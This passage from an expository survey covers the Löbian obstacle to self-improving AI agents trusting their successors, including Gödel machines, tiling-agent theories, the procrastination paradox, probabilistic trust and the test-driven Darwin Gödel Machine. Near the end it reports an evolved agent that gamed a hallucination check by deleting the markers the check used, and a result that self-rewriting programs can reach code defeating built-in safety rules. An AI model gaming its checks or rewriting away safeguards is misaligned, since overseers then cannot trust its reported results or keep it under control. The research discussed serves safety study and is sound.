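If S is sound, staying leads to 600 and the machine should switch. To prove that it should switch, the machine must rule out the 889 and every later approval up to step 366, since even an approval at that step would yield 624. One way would be to prove that S contains no proof in favour of such a program. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if S proved that any statement was unprovable in S, it would prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber's relaxed rule, with ≥ in place of >, does not help, because the machine would still have to show that staying yields at most 623.

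The machine stays with a worse plan because it cannot prove that an error in its own reasoning won't lead to higher utility.

### Rewrites that need no such trust

Schmidhuber's reply that the first proof already covers all later self-changes is correct once the machine has such a proof. But the Löbian obstacle concerns whether the machine can find one, which his optimality theorem doesn't address. In the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, one participant noted that the theorem makes the first rewrite look like an immediate jump to optimality, and asked whether the machine would ever find a rewrite that good or would search forever. He thought Löb's theorem might be only one of many obstacles, since the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may be unable to prove it optimal.

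The machine does not always need to trust later proofs. In the original lever example, the cap on reward decides the comparison whether or not the searcher's later reasoning is sound. The lever program doesn't search for proofs, so it produces none that the machine would have to trust.

Another case is when the machine finds a version of its problem solver e that gives the same outputs in fewer cycles, and can keep the proof searcher running exactly as before. The same later approvals, good or bad, then follow whether or not it switches, so the machine only has to compare what differs. Another participant in the discussion made the similar point that a Gödel machine avoids some Löbian difficulties because the target theorem compares the new design with the old one. The advantage disappears if the saved cycles go to the searcher, which would then reach proofs that the old version never would.

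The participant who had asked about the first rewrite also suggested keeping the searcher fixed and letting it improve only the program that acts in the world. Such a searcher should find many easy speedups without being blocked by Löb's theorem. The reply was that a program acting in the world might alter the searcher, so the searcher would still have to reason about itself.

Agents can occasionally trust successors that use the same theory. In the quit-or-explode model, suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every agent begins its list with the claim that continuing yields some amount just below the full total. If it were provable that all the agents continue, each agent's first claim would be provable too, and so each would continue. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if it is provable that all continue, then all continue". By Löb's theorem, Peano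 arithmetic then proves that they all continue. But the argument fails if a claim about exploding comes before the correct claim about continuing, so *A simple model of the loebstacle* concludes that such circular reasoning is not a robust basis for trust.

Löb's theorem blocks one natural justification for approving a successor, namely that its actions will be good because it acts only on proofs in S. The theorem does not rule out proofs that bound the successor's results, follow its behaviour in detail or show that it is equivalent to the present program, or successors that use a weaker theory. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the obstacle forbids full certification of a successor. That is right if certification means endorsing everything the successor might prove in the same theory, but too strong if it means proving that the successor will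 do well.

### Whether a finite lifetime helps

A Gödel machine's lifetime T limits the length of any proof it can write or check, so it needs a guarantee only for proofs within that limit. S can prove this guarantee for any fixed limit. For any statement P and length n, there are only finitely many texts of at most n characters, and S can reproduce a check of all of them. If one is a proof of P, then S proves P. Otherwise, S proves that none of them is. In both cases, S proves "if P has a proof of at most n characters, then P".

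Checking every text is infeasible, since even a two-symbol alphabet allows more than 10^30 texts of 100 characters. Logicians have found shorter proofs for the most important case, the statement that S has no proof of length n that ends in a contradiction. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys the results. S can prove this statement with a proof whose length is polynomial in n. Harvey Friedman showed that the proof must have length at least n^ε for some ε above 0, and for one type of proof system the minimum is on the order of n/log² n. In such a system, the proof's length grows nearly in proportion to n, and possibly faster. If it grew as n², a hypothetical rate, ruling out contradictions in proofs of up to a million characters would take a proof of about a trillion characters.

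If T is fixed and the environment is deterministic and known, this removes the obstacle in principle. Any proof of a false claim about total reward would contradict a proof that reproduces the run, so a guarantee that covers proofs of both lengths rules out the false claim. In the 0.7 lever case, the machine only has to prove that its searcher will approve nothing better between steps 100 and 366.

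But it has to do so quickly, because every step of delay lowers the payoff by 0.7, and after step 132 the lever is no longer worth more than the 600 from staying. The machine would have 32 steps to complete a proof covering 266 steps of its own search. The guarantee also applies only to the axioms and observations it was written for, and *state2theorem* keeps adding new ones.

A single proof for all lengths would take much less work, since the machine could insert whatever n it needed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why the machine cannot have one. Suppose S proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, S then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For efficient proof systems, any f that grows faster than log k should be enough. S would therefore be inconsistent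 if the supposition held for every statement, including "0 = 1". *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gets a related result from Friedman's bound. A general proof of consistency would give a proof of each particular case in about log n characters, which is fewer than the bound allows.

Changing theories doesn't seem to make the proofs shorter either. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Pudlák and others conjecture that if a much weaker theory proves that Peano arithmetic has no contradictions up to a given length, the proof will be much longer than that length. For a successor with a stronger theory, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a theory S has no proofs of length polynomial in n that S plus the axiom that S is consistent has no contradictions up to length n.

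Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that real agents are always bounded. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he argued by comparison with chess that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is too confused to build a program that plays well with limited power. The comparison is reasonable as a research strategy, but it assumes that the unbounded problem is easier. For self-trust, limiting proof length makes it possible to prove something that is otherwise unprovable, though the proof may require more computation than any machine can perform.

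A machine with a finite life can also run a candidate instead of reasoning about it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, also prove that no algorithm can recognise improvements in general. The proof constructs a candidate that behaves badly if the algorithm accepts it and well if the algorithm rejects it. When running time and the number of candidates are limited, simulating every candidate finds an improvement if the list contains one. But simulation measures improvement only within the time limit, and the paper constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises that limited score and lowers the true one. A Gödel machine with a known T could avoid this by setting the limit at the end of its life. It would then have to simulate a successor's whole remaining life before switching to it, which might leave no time to use the successor.

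## Ways round the obstacle, and self-improvement without proof

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from assuming that every proof in its own theory is correct, but not from assuming this about a different theory. The earliest remedies therefore give the parent agent and its successor different theories.

### Stacks and chains of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest remedy in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. It begins with a theory S₀, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. S₁ consists of S₀ plus axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, S₂ adds the same axioms about S₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in S₇ can approve a successor that reasons in S₆, because the axioms of S₇ include the premise that whatever S₆ proves is true. The agent could not prove the same premise about S₇ itself. The successor can approve one that uses S₅. After seven rewrites the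 agent reasons in S₀, and it can't use this argument again. Fallenstein and Soares point out that these theories are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which logicians usually assume anyway when they show that ZFC is consistent.

Designers could start much higher, since the axioms follow a simple pattern. But an agent that started with a billion levels and made a thousand such rewrites a second would run out in less than twelve days. Each rewrite also leaves the successor with a weaker theory than its parent's, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

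Herreshoff found an infinite chain of theories. Each theory proves the next one sound on a condition it can check, for example that none of the first n proofs in set theory ends in a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the condition holds at every position, and agents can keep approving successors forever. However, every theory in the chain also proves that the condition fails somewhere, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. An agent that believed this might abandon everything else to search for the contradiction.

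Benja Fallenstein's remedy, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory throughout but gives up one step of assurance at each handover. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the axiom that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. An agent acts only after proving that its action is safe for κ steps.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same rule. The successor will have a proof that whatever it does is safe for κ steps, and from this the parent can infer that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, so the parent gets the κ steps of safety it needed to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the axiom always yields one step less of safety than the successor proved. Since κ can be any number,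 the guarantee has no time limit.

The method suits goals of avoiding something, because the argument can start from a statement such as "Nothing explodes within 0 steps", which is automatically true. An agent can't use the argument to leave a necessary task to its successor, because it would have to start from a statement such as "The agent presses the button within 0 steps", which isn't automatically true.

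### The procrastination paradox

Leaving tasks to a successor can go badly wrong. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that a later self will. It concludes that the button will be pressed even if it waits, so it waits. It can repeat this reasoning at every step, so it never presses the button.

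In the formal version, the fallback policy is to press the button, which is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same agent achieves from the next step on. If the agent's theory had an axiom that its own proofs are correct, the agent could prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. An agent using ordinary set theory can't complete this proof, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake here, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

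The stack passes this test, since an agent that starts at S₇ can wait at most seven times before it must press. On Herreshoff's chain, the agent could wait forever, proving at each step that it will press the button later. Yudkowsky used this scenario in a 2013 note to prove the general result that if each theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, then all of them are unsound.

### Trust in a restricted class of statements

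An infinite sequence of sound theories is possible if each one proves less than the full soundness of the next. In a sequence that Fallenstein found, each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true if they have the form "for every time t, this checkable property holds". The property could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If a statement of this form is false, a finite computation will show this. "The agent will press the button some day" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it.

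Fallenstein and Soares adapted this result to agents that maximise utility. They discount future utility, so the amount an agent could still gain shrinks towards zero over time. A plan is then at least as good as the fallback if and only if, at every time, the utility the plan has gained so far plus the most it could still gain is no less than what the fallback has gained by any time.

For example, suppose an agent can earn at most 1 unit of utility at each step, and that utility counts fully at the first step, half at the second, a quarter at the third and so on. Pressing the button at once earns 1. An agent that has waited for two steps has earned nothing and can earn at most 1/2 from then on. Two steps are therefore enough to refute the claim that waiting for ever is as good as pressing now.

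An agent of this kind can justify an unlimited series of rewrites while keeping most of its design intact, but only if its designers accept discounting and its environment and utilities are computable. Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, worked out what else a parent has to prove. A causal graph is a network in which the value of each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. The parent is one node, and its actions can program another. A parent that reasons in S can approve a suggester-verifier successor that reasons in S′ if it can prove four things:

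- The successor either follows its fallback policy or takes an action that S′ proves to be at least as good.
- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's.
- S′ is sound.
- The parent's action will certainly install the successor's program.

No physical machine could be certain of the last condition, since hardware fails and other agents interfere. Soares therefore replaces the second and fourth conditions with a single comparison that includes the chance of failure. As an invented example, suppose installation works 90% of the time, the successor's fallback is worth 10, and a failed installation is worth 2. The attempt is then worth at least 9.2. This argument justifies the attempt if the parent's own fallback is worth 9, but not if it is worth 9.5.

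Soares's example of an environment where some agents could meet the conditions is Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build other robots. But the requirement that S prove S′ sound is the Löbian obstacle again. Designers who have a suitable pair of theories can use his result to see what remains to be proved, but it doesn't provide the pair.

### Agents that use probabilities

Another approach replaces proof with degrees of belief. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

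This small gap prevents a contradiction. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1/2". If G's probability were below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G. If it were above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore probability 0 to G. So G's probability must be exactly 1/2, and the system cannot determine whether it is slightly below.

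The paper shows that such an assignment exists, but no practical computer could calculate it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based agents, so the paradox comes from an agent trusting its successor too much and not from formal proof itself.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they respond to each situation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

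A standard example shows why updateless agents have less reason to rewrite themselves. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Many agents would refuse to pay after seeing heads, so before the flip they would want to rewrite themselves into agents that pay, while an updateless agent would pay without being rewritten.

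Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of three theorems, each concluding that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

| How the agent chooses | What the theorem assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It picks a whole policy at once | Utility depends only on outward behaviour | One calculation settles every choice, so the agent never has to trust a later one |
| It picks one response at a time | The same, and its separate choices never trap it in a worse overall policy | The second assumption comes close to stating the conclusion |
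| It picks one response at a time, knowing its decision rule but not its future actions | Five narrower conditions | The agent must already know, or overestimate, how good its future choice will be |

An agent that makes each choice separately can end up with a worse outcome, as another of their examples shows. An agent picks red or green twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It wins $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it picks red on the other occasion, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green only $1, so it picks red both times. This agent would gain from a rewrite that forced it to pick green both times.

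The third theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the best response to each individual observation is also part of the best combination. It also assumes that a self-modification changes only one future response and cannot force further modifications, and that the environment does not reward or punish the modification itself. Under these assumptions, forcing a future response is worth no more than having the best possible response to that observation. Since the agent knows that its decision rule will choose the response it estimates to be best, it gains nothing by forcing one.

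This is closer to real trust, because the agent relies on a rule whose results it cannot yet predict. But it must value the result as accurately as if it could predict it, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also leave out the limits on computation that any real agent faces. They plan to build on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that kept to the commitments it would have made at the start might act on nonsense. Demski and colleagues offer a conjecture about how to fix this. Even the theorems they have proved concern only what the agent prefers given its own beliefs, so an agent with false beliefs could be content to leave a dangerous successor unchanged.

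### Testing instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their system rewrites its own code and tests the results on programming tasks. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

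The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents as possible starting points for later changes, which helps its search escape local optima. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, which a system that accepted only improvements would have rejected. A Gödel machine handles the same difficulty by including the value of later rewrites in its target theorem.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
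|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (faults in real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best agent scored lower on the full Polyglot set than on the 50 tasks, as one would expect after picking the highest scorer from many candidates on a small sample. Still, much of the improvement was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. With a newer language model, the evolved design scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the original design scored 19.0%. The improvements included finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and selects the best.

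A test score can also rise without the agent improving. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the check relied on, without fixing the hallucination. If the utility function had been the check's output, requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers was worthwhile.

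The system cannot rewrite its language model, its archive, its method of choosing parents, or the step that turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable in a later version. That version also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and some of what it learned about improving itself carried over to grading mathematics. Its designers state that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

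The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* places these systems in a line of work that includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine. That system guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, rather than only by the agent's own score. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of judging a rewrite by everything that follows from it, although the system estimates that value from samples instead of proving it.

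In a July 2026 paper, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that a self-simulating program can make the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The equivalence holds only after they replace the program's evaluator with a proof checker and its modifier with a proof searcher. They do not claim that any current language model meets their conditions.

They discuss Löb's theorem but do not solve the problem it raises. Their general design avoids it by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of simulated steps. The version that matches the Gödel machine has to prove Schmidhuber's target theorem about the whole future, so it meets the same obstacle as the original. The equivalence proof doesn't mention this obstacle but still holds, because two machines that get stuck in the same places are still equivalent.

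Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that such a program can reach any source code through some series of rewrites, so no safety rule written into it is permanently secure. They conclude that safeguards must be placed where the program cannot change them. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows that a dangerous rewrite is possible but not that an agent with strict standards would make it.

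### Whether self-improvement needs proof

In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post on tiling agents, critics doubted that a self-improving AI would need proofs. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might make a billion successive modifications, and that he wanted to keep the risk from compounding across them.

The calculation supports his claim if the risks are independent. To keep the total chance of disaster below 1% over a billion modifications, the risk from each must be below about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot establish a risk that low. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its strongest candidates on 200 SWE-bench tasks, and even a perfect record on 200 representative tasks would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

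But a system that tests its changes can also undo them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working ancestor, so a bad rewrite need not affect the rest of the archive. The risk compounds when a rewrite does irreversible harm before anyone notices, or damages the part of the system that would detect the harm. Proof is most valuable for these rewrites, and a designer could reasonably require it for them while relying on tests for changes such as a new editing tool.

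Fallenstein and Soares defend a limited role for proof on other grounds. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving AIs to use it whenever they aim for very high confidence in some property of a successor's code.

Finding such proofs has become much easier since that exchange. By late 2026, AI systems had settled long-standing open problems in mathematics and had written some of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. A Gödel machine that used a modern AI to suggest proofs could search far more effectively than one that used Schmidhuber's original proof searcher. It wouldn't depend on the AI being right, because it would check every proof before acting.

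Improving an agent's proof search does not let it prove that its own theory is sound, because no such proof exists. A proof checker also cannot verify that axioms about the world are true.
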